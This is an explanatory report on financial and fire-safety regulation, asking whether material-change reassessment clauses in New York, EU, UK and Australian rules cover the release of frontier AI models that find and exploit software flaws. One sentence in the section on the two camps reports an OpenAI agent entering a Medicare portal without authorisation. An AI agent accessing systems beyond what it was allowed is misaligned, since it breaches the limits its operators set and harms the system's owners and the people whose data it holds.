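# Can technology-neutral risk rules handle frontier AI by requiring reassessment after material change?

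## Rules that name no technology and the duty to reassess risk

A technology-neutral rule sets a duty or an outcome without naming the technology a firm must use to meet it. Under emissions trading, for example, a government puts a price on carbon and lets power companies decide how to emit less. Much business regulation works the same way. Banks must have adequate systems for managing risk, for instance, but the law does not specify the software. The European Union wrote the idea into its telecoms law in 2002, according to Ojanen's *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (2025), and has relied on it in digital policy ever since.

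Lawmakers like rules that name no technology because they last. A rule that names a product goes out of date with the product and can give its maker an advantage over rivals. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops described a trade-off in which a more abstract law survives longer but makes it harder for a firm to tell in advance what the law requires. Koops proposed mixing abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically. Reed's *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) added that advocates use the phrase "technology neutrality" in several senses, and doubted that neutrality always achieves what legislators want.

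A principles-based regime states broad duties and leaves firms to decide how to meet them, under a supervisor's eye. Such regimes overlap with technology-neutral ones, but a rule can be technology-neutral and still very precise, such as a limit on how many minutes a payment system may be down. The best-known principles-based regime belonged to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, whose eleven Principles for Business used terms like skill, care and diligence. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, lists the FSA's reasons for relying on them: detailed rules had failed to stop misconduct such as the misselling of financial products, principles would adapt better to a changing market, senior managers could read them, and firms would attend to the spirit of a rule instead of its letter. The FSA still kept a handbook of several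 thousand pages to supplement the principles.

Black also warns that a firm that cannot tell what an enforcer will accept may become very cautious, or may do the minimum and call it compliance. Supervisors have discretion in applying a principle, but they tend to interpret it conservatively where politicians show little appetite for tough enforcement. Principles-based regulation also relies on firms' compliance departments, which research at the time found to be among the weaker parts of their internal controls. After the financial crisis, Black (2010) wrote in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that the reputation of the approach had taken "a severe battering", but that detailed rules had not done much better. The crisis is therefore poor evidence for simply replacing principles with detailed rules.

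The case of TSB, a British retail bank, shows how slowly such rules can be enforced. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' data to a new IT platform, which immediately began to fail. The failures affected every branch and a significant proportion of TSB's 5.2 million customers, and the bank did not return to normal until December. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) together fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022, more than four and a half years after the migration. They did not need a rule about data migration. According to a law firm's note, Geldards' *TSB fined £48.65m by the FCA and PRA for operational resilience failings*, the FCA relied on two of its general principles, including the duty to have adequate risk management systems.

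### The landlord's fire assessment

A firm can meet a broad duty on the day it writes its risk assessment and breach it a year later without doing anything, because circumstances have changed. The usual remedy is a material-change trigger, a clause that requires a new or updated risk assessment when a change is large enough to matter.

Fire law in England and Wales includes a plain duty to reassess risk. *The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005* requires the "responsible person" for a building (an employer, whoever runs the building as a business, or failing that the owner) to make a suitable and sufficient assessment of the risk from fire. That person must review the assessment regularly, and particularly when there is reason to suspect that it is no longer valid or when there has been "a significant change in the matters to which it relates". They must change the assessment if the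 review shows that it needs changing.

In a block of flats, the Order covers the communal areas and the front door of each flat but not the inside of the flats, according to guidance from Northamptonshire Fire and Rescue Service. Suppose the landlord knocks through a ground-floor wall to make a bicycle store beside the stairs. The old assessment assumed an enclosed stairwell, which the building no longer has. The landlord now has to work out whether smoke could fill the stairs, whether the alarm can be heard in the store and whether tenants on the top floor still have a way out. The checklist in Cheshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Fire risk assessment* ends with the most important question, whether the existing safety measures are still adequate after the review.

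The building work is an internal change, meaning one that the responsible firm or person made. The landlord knows the date and has the builder's invoice. An external change is one in the surroundings that the firm did not make. For example, a laboratory might find that a wall panel, fitted years ago in thousands of buildings, burns much faster than anyone thought, even though the block itself is unchanged. The Order's own examples of significant change are all internal (to the premises, the protective measures or the organisation of work). Its wording about suspecting that an assessment is no longer valid seems broad enough to cover the panel, but the landlord would first have to hear about the laboratory's finding.

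### Frontier models and the three ways they reach a firm

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the list keeps changing. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Third Way, counted seven in mid-May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 from the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 by early June and was offering Opus 5.5 by October. A law naming Opus 4.7 would have been out of date within weeks. Legislators who want to name the category mostly rely on a proxy, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and laws in California and New York set it at 10^26. Sexton cites a projection that 239 models will have passed the higher threshold by 2030, so this proxy also becomes outdated.

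Such a model can reach a regulated firm by three routes. They follow from the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), in which the Financial Policy Committee, the body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, described how AI might cause problems in finance. The same routes exist for a hospital or a power company.

The firm may use the model itself, for example to help decide who gets a loan. This is an internal change that somebody at the firm presumably approved.

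A supplier may also build the model into something the firm already buys, such as fraud-detection software. The firm may then not know which model the software uses, or when the supplier replaced it. In a 2024 survey, around half of the responding financial firms reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they use. The Committee cited this figure when discussing firms' widespread reliance on vendors' models. It also worried that many firms depend on the same few providers and could not switch quickly if one failed.

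The remaining route is through attackers. A firm's risk rises when criminals can use the model to break into it, even if the firm has not bought or installed any AI, or has banned it from its offices. The routes can also combine, since a firm's own AI systems may have weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2025 the Committee wrote only that AI *could* make attackers more capable. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview as a model already able to surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine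 running it just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

Anthropic gave access to the model only to eleven launch partners, of which JPMorganChase was the only bank, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did this so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, the partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, with power, water and healthcare better represented. In October it moved to three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals.

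The restriction gave defenders some time, but not much. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and one rival already did. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which a model must find and exploit a planted flaw. Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released weeks later, passed 71.4%.

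A test with planted flaws differs from an attack on a live bank, but the bulletin also includes evidence from real software. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the announcement. The number of critical vulnerabilities published across all software rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026, although the bulletin cautions that the count also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking. It puts the cost of a full attack at $5,000 to $10,000 using Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 using the cheapest models. According to Anthropic, flaws can now be found faster than they can be verified, disclosed and patched. This lengthens the remediation window, the time between a flaw's discovery and its repair, during which an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it.

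A bank outside Anthropic's programme had the same code, staff, suppliers and customers on 8 April as on 6 April. Supervisors spent the following months answering whether it had undergone a material change, a question that lawyers could once have treated as theoretical.

### Two answers

One camp holds that the existing rules suffice if firms and supervisors apply them faster. The Bank of England had defended this position six days before the announcement, in a letter from its deputy governor Sarah Breeden to a parliamentary committee that had accused it of a "wait and see" approach to AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the charge, pointing to "technology-agnostic" principles on model risk that the Bank had written in 2023 with AI in mind, to its constant monitoring, and to two scenarios of AI-equipped attackers that a joint group of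 authorities and firms had published for banks to test themselves against. On this view, Mythos Preview calls for no new statute, because a bank already has to manage cyber risk and its supervisor can already demand to see how. Aldasoro and colleagues lean the same way when they suggest that regulators translate existing principles into practical toolkits. Some of the support for this camp is weaker than it looks. Breeden cites a consultation in which many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely, but that finding is about whether the rules get in firms' way and doesn't show whether they protect the public.

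Opponents argue that sector rules leave gaps that only AI-specific law can fill. A financial regulator has power over banks but usually not over the company that trained the model, which is outside its regulatory perimeter (the firms and activities it has power over). However often banks reassess, they do not decide who gets the next model or with what safeguards. Anthropic made that choice for Mythos Preview by itself, and warned that other companies could release similar models without protections against misuse. Hildebrandt (2013) had already argued that technology-neutral law needs technology-specific law to compensate for it, and Ojanen came to a related conclusion about the AI Act. Australia's government has now taken this side. After an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) entered a portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, without authorisation, the government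 decided to create an AI regulator and require reporting of AI breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). It also plans "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Better security might have kept the agent out, but a duty on the portal's operator to reassess its risks would not have bound the company that ran the agent. Thibault Schrepel, however, argues in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* that AI develops unpredictably, which makes a lasting AI statute very hard to write.

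### Five links

Both camps need to know how well the trigger works when a regulated firm has the power to act. It works only if five things happen in order.

1. Someone notices the change. The landlord can hardly miss the builders. A bank needs a person whose job includes reading model announcements and suppliers' release notes.
2. Someone with authority judges the change material. For an external change there may be no invoice, project or budget line to prompt the decision.
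3. The firm reassesses, which means reopening the assumptions in the old assessment (how long an attacker needs to exploit a flaw, for instance) and not just putting a new date on it.
4. The firm changes its controls where the new assessment calls for it. It might patch in days instead of weeks, or disconnect an old system that nobody can patch.
5. Someone checks the result. An auditor or supervisor looks for under-reaction: a response that comes too late, or changes too little, for the change in risk that was known at the time.

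If each of the five links held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Real links are probably not independent, since a firm that is bad at noticing is likely to be bad at reassessing, so failures would cluster in the same firms. If each link took two weeks, the chain would take ten, by which time OpenAI had matched Mythos Preview.

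The early steps are also the hardest to check. A supervisor can find the flaws in a bad reassessment, but if the firm never noticed the change, there is only an old assessment with nothing visibly wrong with it.

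## How to read a material-change clause

Whether a bank outside Anthropic's programme had to do anything on 8 April 2026 depended first on the wording of the rules that bound it. Most material-change clauses combine a yearly review with a duty to reassess when something important changes, but small differences in wording decide whether a new AI model that someone else holds counts as an important change. A reader can find those differences by asking five questions.

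1. Which changes count? A clause may cover internal changes, external changes or both. Look at what the word "change" attaches to, and whose it is. "Changes to the firm's systems" leaves out everything an attacker does, while "changes in threats" takes it in.
2. How large must the change be? Find the adjective (material, major, significant) and then what it describes. Some clauses measure the change itself and others measure its effect on risk. Editing one line of a firewall's settings is a tiny change that may expose a whole database. Moving to a new data centre is a huge one that may leave the risk where it was.
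3. Who decides? Usually the firm does, and its supervisor may disagree later. Check whether the rulebook gives the job to a named officer or to the board.
4. When is the assessment due? "Before", "upon" and "whenever" are different deadlines, and many clauses add a yearly minimum. The minimum alone is slow. A bank that reviews its assessment every 1 January would have got round to Mythos Preview almost nine months after the announcement.
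5. What must follow? It could be a document, new controls or a report to the regulator. The clause itself often requires only an updated assessment, and the duty to act on it sits elsewhere in the same rulebook, so a reader has to keep going past the clause.

### New York's 23 NYCRR 500.9

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) supervises state-licensed banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500 of Title 23 of the state's rules (23 NYCRR 500), took effect in March 2017. The regulation aims to set minimum standards that let firms' programmes "keep pace with technological advances", according to the introduction to the 2017 text, reproduced in Arnold & Porter's *Redline Comparison of Revised Proposed 23 NYCRR 500*. Section 500.9 requires a periodic risk assessment, on which a firm must base the rest of its cybersecurity programme.

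In 2017 a firm had to update the assessment "as reasonably necessary" when "the covered entity's information systems", its nonpublic information or its business operations changed. A covered entity is anyone who holds, or should hold, a NYDFS licence, and nonpublic information is mostly customers' personal data and sensitive business data. Everything on the list belongs to the firm, so it did not include outside changes such as a criminal getting a new hacking tool.

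NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* removed the list in 2023. A firm must now review and update its assessment as reasonably necessary, at least once a year, and "whenever a change in the business or technology causes a material change" to its cyber risk. The deletion matters as much as the yearly minimum and the "whenever" trigger, which were more widely noticed, because "as reasonably necessary" used to apply only to changes in the firm's own systems, data and operations and now has no such limit.

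Under New York's clause, even a small change in business or technology requires reassessment if it materially changes the firm's cyber risk. This is sensible but slightly circular, since a firm can't know that its risk has changed materially until it has looked at the risk, which is most of what the clause requires. In practice, a firm needs a quick screening step before the full reassessment.

The section does not say who decides whether a change is material, but other parts of the regulation narrow down who that could be. The chief information security officer (CISO) must report material cybersecurity issues to the board or senior officers in a "timely" way, and the board must understand enough about cybersecurity to oversee it. NYDFS can request all the documentation.

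The word "whenever" does not set a deadline in days. A firm can reassess before a change that it schedules itself. According to the Fingerlakes1.com staff report *New York tells financial firms to update cyber risk assessments* (2026), NYDFS guidance from September 2026 calls for firms to reassess before or after a material technology change such as a system migration. When the change is external, the firm can rarely reassess beforehand.

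After a material change, section 500.9 itself requires only a documented, updated assessment. The controls come in through section 500.2, which requires the whole programme to be "based on" that assessment. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes how NYDFS enforced this link against EyeMed, a vision-benefits company that suffered a data breach through a mailbox its risk assessment had not covered. NYDFS reasoned that the assessment was inadequate and that EyeMed could not have based a proper programme on it. The company paid a $4.5 million fine, even before the 2023 amendment. Frankfurt Kurnit worries that almost any breach could make an assessment look inadequate in hindsight, because almost every breach involves some control that failed. A firm that ignored a new model and then lost data to someone using it would face the same reasoning.

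### Whose technology?

New York's trigger refers to "a change in the business or technology". Does a firm have to update its assessment if the technology that changed belongs to an attacker?

The case against counting changes outside the firm starts with grammar. "The business" can only mean the covered entity's business, since nobody would call an attacker's new tool a change in "the business". "Technology" shares the same "the", so the natural reading is the firm's own technology. The next sentence of the section seems to confirm this, because there NYDFS requires the assessment to allow a firm to revise its controls "to respond to technological developments and evolving threats". Those words cover developments outside the firm, and lawyers usually presume that different words in the same provision mean different things. On this view, evolving threats affect what an assessment has to contain,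 but only the firm's own changes affect when it is due.

An early draft of the amendment offers some further support, since NYDFS referred there to "a material change to the technical or business operations of the covered entity", which looks like a longer version of the same idea. But the phrase came from the definition of a privileged user account and was dropped from the final text. It can also support the opposite reading, because it shows that the drafters knew how to add "of the covered entity" when they wanted to.

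The best argument for including the attacker's technology is that the 2023 amendment moved the words "the covered entity's". The old text attached them to the things that changed, and the new text attaches them to the cyber risk. NYDFS could have limited the trigger to changes inside the firm by leaving the words where they were. Elsewhere, the same amendment requires a firm to scan for weaknesses promptly after any "material system changes", so NYDFS had a phrase for changes to the firm's own systems and did not use it in section 500.9.

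The rule's purpose also supports this side. When NYDFS explained what had changed since 2017, it first said that attackers had become more sophisticated and more numerous, and that attacks had become easier to carry out. A trigger that attackers' progress could never set off would be an odd response. The "evolving threats" sentence fits this purpose, since a firm can hardly revise its controls in response to a threat that its assessment ignores for eleven months.

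However, that sentence alone is not enough to support the argument. It was already there in 2017, next to a trigger that plainly covered only the firm's own changes, and it did not widen that trigger over the next six years.

The wording alone leaves the question close, because the grammar supports one reading and the deletion supports the other. NYDFS has since taken the broad view. According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Risk Assessments* (2026), an NYDFS letter lists frontier AI models among the developments that may materially change a firm's cyber risk. The letter creates no new rule, but New York courts generally defer to an agency's rational reading of its own regulation, so a bank arguing for the narrow reading would start at a disadvantage.

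The bank would also gain less than it hoped, because even if "technology" means only the firm's own, the duty to update "as reasonably necessary" now has no such limit. A model that cuts the cost of attacking a bank to a few thousand dollars seems likely to make an update necessary. The bank would, however, gain room for judgement. "Whenever" requires it to update once its risk has materially changed, but under "as reasonably necessary" it could argue that waiting for its December review was reasonable, and an examiner would have to show otherwise.

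### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

*Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Article 8 covers internal and external change in separate paragraphs.

Article 8(3) of DORA requires a risk assessment "upon each major change in the network and information system infrastructure", or in the processes and procedures that affect the functions and assets depending on it. The trigger is a change inside the firm, so a laboratory's release of a model does not by itself require a reassessment. The trigger also depends on the size of the change rather than its effects, so a small change with large effects may not require one either. Article 9 covers some of these cases by separately requiring firms to manage every change to information and communication technology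 systems. DORA does not define "major", and it exempts the smallest firms from Article 8(3).

Article 8(2) also covers risks from outside the firm. Firms must "on a continuous basis" identify all sources of ICT risk and assess the cyber threats and vulnerabilities relevant to them. They must also review their risk scenarios at least yearly. Because the duty to identify and assess risks is continuous, it applies however small a change is.

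DORA therefore avoids New York's argument about whose technology counts, but a breach of its continuous duty is harder to show than a failure to reassess after a change. If a bank moved its data centre in June, an examiner can ask for the assessment that Article 8(3) required, and the bank either has one or doesn't. An examiner has no such test for whether the same bank was continuously assessing threats in April, because that duty isn't tied to a particular date, and a bank that subscribes to a threat-intelligence feed will presumably say it was.

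A supervisor can set the date for a reassessment. Under Article 6(5), a firm must review its whole framework for managing ICT risk once a year, after a major incident, and following supervisory instructions. A new model that has not yet caused an incident does not trigger a review by itself, but an authority could trigger one by sending its banks an instruction about the model. Each bank would then have to report on the review if the authority asked.

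Article 8(7) requires a specific assessment of legacy ICT systems at least yearly, as well as before and after a firm connects new technologies or applications to them. Often nobody can patch these systems, so a model that is good at finding flaws affects them most. However, the release of such a model does not by itself trigger a reassessment under Article 8(7).

### SYSC 15A in the United Kingdom

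The FCA's operational resilience rules, in chapter SYSC 15A of its Handbook, took effect in March 2022 and apply to banks, insurers, payment firms and larger investment firms. A firm must identify its important business services, such as letting people make payments, and set an impact tolerance for each one, meaning the most disruption tolerable before customers or markets suffer serious harm. It must be able to stay within each tolerance during a "severe but plausible" disruption.

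The firm has to keep its list of services and its tolerances under review, particularly when there is "a material change to the firm's business or the market in which it operates", and in any case within a year of the last assessment. The word "market" means the clause covers some changes outside the firm, but a market is made up of customers, competitors and products. If a rival bank closes its branches and 100,000 people start relying on this bank's app, the market has changed. A model that helps criminals break into networks doesn't obviously change any market the bank sells in. The reader therefore has to check which kinds of external change a clause covers.

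The words "in particular" make the listed occasions for review examples, so the firm must keep the matter under review even when none of them has occurred. The word "plausible" does more to make the rules cover new models. Suppose a bank tested itself against losing one data centre for a day, and rejected as far-fetched an attack that takes down both for a week. If a new model makes that attack realistic, the bank's duty to stay within its tolerances now covers it, even if none of the listed occasions has occurred. The bank then has to withstand a more severe disruption, and possibly no clause specifies when it must recognise the change.

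The FCA also requires firms to run scenario tests regularly, as well as after a material change to the business, the services or the tolerances, and after making improvements in response to an earlier test. The firm must then have an up-to-date written self-assessment, which the board approves and the FCA can demand to see.

### Australia's CPS 234

Prudential Standard CPS 234, issued by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), has bound Australian banks, insurers and pension funds since July 2019. It requires a firm to "actively maintain" its information security capability, which means its resources, skills and controls, with respect to "changes in vulnerabilities and threats". This includes changes in threats that come from the firm's own assets or its business environment. CPS 234 therefore mainly addresses changes outside the firm and gives the firm's own changes as an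 example, whereas New York's clause leaves room to dispute whether outside changes are covered.

APRA relies on proportionality rather than a size threshold. Security must be commensurate with the threats, and firms must test their controls at a frequency that reflects, among other things, "the rate at which the vulnerabilities and threats change". According to the Bank for International Settlements, the daily number of critical vulnerabilities published nearly doubled after April 2026, so a bank whose testing timetable still assumed the old rate would need to justify it.

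CPS 234 has the same gap as DORA's Article 8(2). It requires firms to maintain capability but doesn't require a new written assessment, so a firm can comply, or fail to, without producing a dated document. CPS 234 does set one deadline that the other three clauses lack. If a firm discovers a material weakness in its controls and expects that it can't fix it in time, it must notify APRA within ten business days. Reassessing after a model release could therefore lead to a report to the regulator even if no attack has happened. The board is ultimately responsible for all of this.

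### Reading the version in force

Old drafts of Part 500 are still easy to find and to mistake for the rule. Frankfurt Kurnit's note, for example, describes the November 2022 proposal, which would have required the largest firms to have third parties carry out the risk assessment at least every three years. NYDFS dropped that requirement from section 500.9, though the largest firms do need independent audits of their programmes. The codified text in New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Section 500.9*, current to March 2024, has the amended wording, and the whole amendment was in effect by November 2025.

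Summaries of a clause need the same careful reading. WilmerHale's note restates New York's trigger as a change in "the entity's business or technology", but the regulation doesn't include "entity's" there. The added word limits the trigger to the entity's own technology, which is the narrow reading, although the note later reports the regulator's wider one.

The wording of Article 8 of DORA quoted here is the adopted text. Readers may also come across a copy that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) marked up with amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The amendments are highlighted in blue, which disappears when the text is pasted into a plain file. The Commission had bundled them with changes to other digital laws, and only the AI part moved quickly. When that part took effect in July 2026, amendments to the EU's data-protection and network-security laws were still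 under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

In Britain, the transitional period for firms to get within their tolerances under SYSC 15A ended in March 2025, so older guides that describe it as still running are out of date.

### The four clauses compared

| | New York: 23 NYCRR 500.9 | EU: DORA Article 8 | UK: SYSC 15A | Australia: CPS 234 |
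|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operative words | "a change in the business or technology" | "each major change"; threats "on a continuous basis" | "material change to the firm's business or the market" | "changes in vulnerabilities and threats" |
| Which changes count | Internal, and external on the regulator's reading | Internal in 8(3); external threats in 8(2) | Internal, plus changes in the firm's market | Internal and external |
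| How large | Enough to change cyber risk materially | "Major" in 8(3); no threshold in 8(2) | Material | No threshold; security must match the threat |
| Who decides | The firm; the CISO reports material issues upwards | The firm; a supervisor can order a review under Article 6(5) | The firm; the board approves the written record | The firm; the board is ultimately responsible |
| When due | Whenever risk materially changes, as reasonably necessary, and at least yearly | Upon a major change; threats continuously; scenarios at least yearly | On a material change, and within a year of the last review | Continuously; testing keeps pace with threats |
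| What must follow | An updated assessment, on which the programme must rest | A risk assessment and updated inventories | Reviewed services and tolerances; a current self-assessment | Adequate capability and controls; notice to APRA of material weaknesses the firm can't fix in time |

### One model release in four cities

Suppose a rival of Anthropic releases a model that finds and exploits software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, and sells it to the public. A banking group has subsidiaries in New York, Frankfurt, London and Sydney that all run the same software. The group hasn't bought or changed anything, but its risk has risen equally in all four cities.

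In Sydney, CPS 234 clearly applies to the release. The subsidiary must assess whether its staff and controls still match the threat. If it finds a material weakness in an old payments system that will take six months to fix and can't be fixed sooner, it has ten days to notify APRA.

Article 8(3) does not require the Frankfurt bank to reassess, because nothing in its infrastructure has changed. Article 8(2) requires it to assess the new threat as part of its continuous work, but the bank need not do a separate assessment unless the supervisor instructs it to.

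The London subsidiary can reasonably argue that neither its business nor its market has changed, so the review clause doesn't set a new review date. Even so, its list of severe but plausible disruptions has probably grown.

In New York, when the subsidiary must update its risk assessment depends on whether the material-change clause covers the attacker's technology or only the subsidiary's own. If it covers the attacker's, the subsidiary must update the assessment once the model has materially changed the subsidiary's cyber risk. Otherwise, it must update when reasonably necessary, and no later than its yearly deadline.

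The results change if the group's fraud-software supplier builds the same model into its product. This change is hard to classify as internal or external, because the software is part of the bank's systems but the supplier made the switch. New York's word "technology" now covers it on either reading, provided the effect on risk is material. Article 8(3) covers it only if the change is major, and a supplier will be inclined to deny that it is. In London it is probably too small to be a material change to the business. CPS 234 applies again, because a change to the bank's own software can create new weaknesses.

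A migration like TSB's in 2018 would clearly trigger all four clauses. Drafters of these rules have usually had this kind of event in mind, a large, planned change that the firm makes itself.

A group like this one would probably do the least work by reassessing once to the Australian standard, which is the widest, and filing the results under each local rule. The London subsidiary would still have the smaller job of recording its reasons if it decides the change did not count. None of the four clauses expressly requires that record, but without it an examiner may be unable to tell from the files whether a bank considered the new model carefully or never heard of it. A dated half-page giving the reasons and naming whoever made the decision would show that the bank considered it.

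## Deciding whether a new AI model counts as a material change: financial regulators in 2026

A bank that wrote such a note in April 2026 had to decide on its own whether Claude Mythos Preview counted as a material change. Over the next few months, most of the main financial regulators published their views, almost all in letters, bulletins or joint statements that left their rules unchanged. A risk officer who received one had to work out whether the regulator regarded the new models as a material change, and whether the document could oblige the bank to act.

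### New York's two letters

On 21 May 2026 NYDFS issued two industry letters for firms to read together, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). One was an advisory to chief information security officers about AI models that speed up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The other was general guidance on what to do in a "heightened cybersecurity threat environment", which can have causes other than AI.

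The sentence most relevant to section 500.9 is in the general guidance. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that NYDFS wrote that "technological developments that materially change cybersecurity risks" may result in a heightened threat environment, and gave the release of frontier AI models as its example. The word "may" applies to the heightened environment and not to the change in risk, so on a close reading NYDFS treats the release of a frontier model as materially changing cyber risk and leaves open only whether the result calls for stronger defences.

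That is very close to the wording of section 500.9, but the section refers to a material change in the covered entity's own risk, while the guidance refers to cybersecurity risks in general. An insurance broker with a handful of client files could argue that criminals have no more reason to attack it than before. NYDFS left little room for this argument when it recommended in the advisory that firms "review and update risk assessments" to account for the new models.

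In the advisory, NYDFS also indicated what an updated assessment might change. It asked firms to re-examine how fast they fix known flaws, how they test AI-written code, how they coordinate with critical suppliers, and whether their monitoring would catch a faster attack. Sidley matches each of these to a section of Part 500 that already binds firms. Section 500.5, for instance, requires them to "timely remediate vulnerabilities". If a bank allows itself 30 days to patch a serious flaw, that may well have been timely when attackers needed weeks to turn a published flaw into a working attack, but it is much harder to defend if they need hours. The bank then has to do more to comply with the same legal text.

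NYDFS chose this approach before Mythos Preview existed. When it amended Part 500 in 2023, it declined to add a separate section on AI and told firms to cover AI-related risks in the assessments they already had to write.

NYDFS states in both letters that they create no new requirements. It called the measures in the guidance "a non-exhaustive list of best practices", some of which may go "beyond the explicit minimum controls" in the regulation, according to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS issues dual guidance on heightened cybersecurity threats, frontier AI risks* points out that NYDFS did not specify which ones. A compliance officer therefore can't tell from the list which measures are already required by law and which are only recommended. Willkie's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters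 Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) correctly notes that the answer depends on each firm's circumstances, but this gives the officer little help in telling them apart.

### How a letter turns up in a settlement

An industry letter can affect enforcement even if it creates no requirement. Sidley notes that NYDFS has cited earlier letters in consent orders, settlements in which a firm agrees to pay a penalty for breaking Part 500. A case involving the car insurers GEICO and Travelers shows the role such warnings play.

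In late 2020 criminals began stealing driver's licence numbers through websites that give instant car insurance quotes, and used them to claim unemployment benefits in other people's names. *Insurance Companies Face $11.3 Million in Fines Due to Cybersecurity Failures* (Copeland, 2024) reports that NYDFS sent an alert to several insurers in January 2021. On 16 February NYDFS issued an industry letter describing the campaign, which Arnold & Porter summarised in *NYDFS Warns of Growing Cyber Campaign to Steal NPI* (2021). As in April 2026, the threat had changed without any change at the firms themselves.

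Attackers took the data of about 116,000 New Yorkers from GEICO, mostly through its agents' quoting tool, which they targeted after the company fixed its public website (Insurance Journal, *New York Fines GEICO $9.75M, Travelers $1.5M Over Auto Insurance Cyber Breaches*, 2024). The lawyers Pepper and Gambino (2024) report in *NYDFS settles with insurance companies over failures in their cybersecurity programs* that NYDFS found GEICO's risk assessment out of date. At the time of the last incident, in November 2021, its latest assessment came from a 2018 penetration test (a commissioned attempt to break in), and the testers had not considered the customer data on its systems. Travelers had received several industry alerts before attackers used stolen passwords to enter its agents' portal and take the licence numbers of about 4,000 New Yorkers. The accounts they used did not yet require a second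 proof of identity. GEICO agreed to pay $9.75 million and Travelers $1.55 million.

GEICO and Travelers paid penalties for violating binding sections of the rules, not for ignoring an alert as such. GEICO had not done regular risk assessments or yearly penetration tests, and Travelers had weak access controls. The alerts made these failures look worse because the firms knew from them what attackers were doing and whom they were targeting.

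The GEICO case is a limited guide to 2026 because the company's assessment was three years old, so it would have been in breach without any alert. The 2024 orders don't settle whether a bank would be in breach if it wrote a good assessment in January 2026, received the letters in May and planned to look again the following January. But if criminals broke in that autumn with the help of a frontier model, investigators would ask what the bank had done since 21 May. Saying that it was waiting for the annual review would be a weak reply, because the regulator had recommended an update in writing.

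### From advice to a deadline

Other regulators gave much the same message with varying firmness, and Britain's wording was the softest. On 15 May the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury judged in a joint statement that frontier models already outperform skilled practitioners in cyber security, and do so faster and at lower cost. They wrote that firms "need to take action" and should be able to fix flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale". According to a footnote, however, the statement "is not intended to introduce new expectations".

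The authorities can deny that their demand for faster repairs is a new expectation, though it sounds like one, because a more capable attacker makes the existing impact tolerances harder to meet. The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded that firms should expect regulators to judge their controls against a more demanding threat. The authorities' statement does not ask firms to redo a risk assessment and sets no deadlines.

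Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, published the bulletin *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026. In it, OSFI "expects" firms to have governance that deals with emerging threats, and refers to its existing guidelines for that. It uses weaker wording for controls, saying firms "should consider" whether their key controls still work at sufficient speed and scale. This is the closest it comes to asking for a reassessment. Firms "can consider" particular measures such as faster patching. An email about the bulletin, which Reuters obtained through an access-to-information request, went to the chief risk, technology and information security officers of banks and insurers.

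OSFI's second bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), deals mainly with AI that firms use themselves. Generative AI produces text, code or images, and agentic AI carries out tasks with some independence. OSFI called recent advances "a material evolution in technology and cyber risk", but it listed measures that firms "can" take and did not require them to reassess. It suggested that firms oblige their suppliers to disclose whether and how they use AI. This would help when a supplier replaces the model inside its product, because a bank cannot easily assess a change it doesn't know about.

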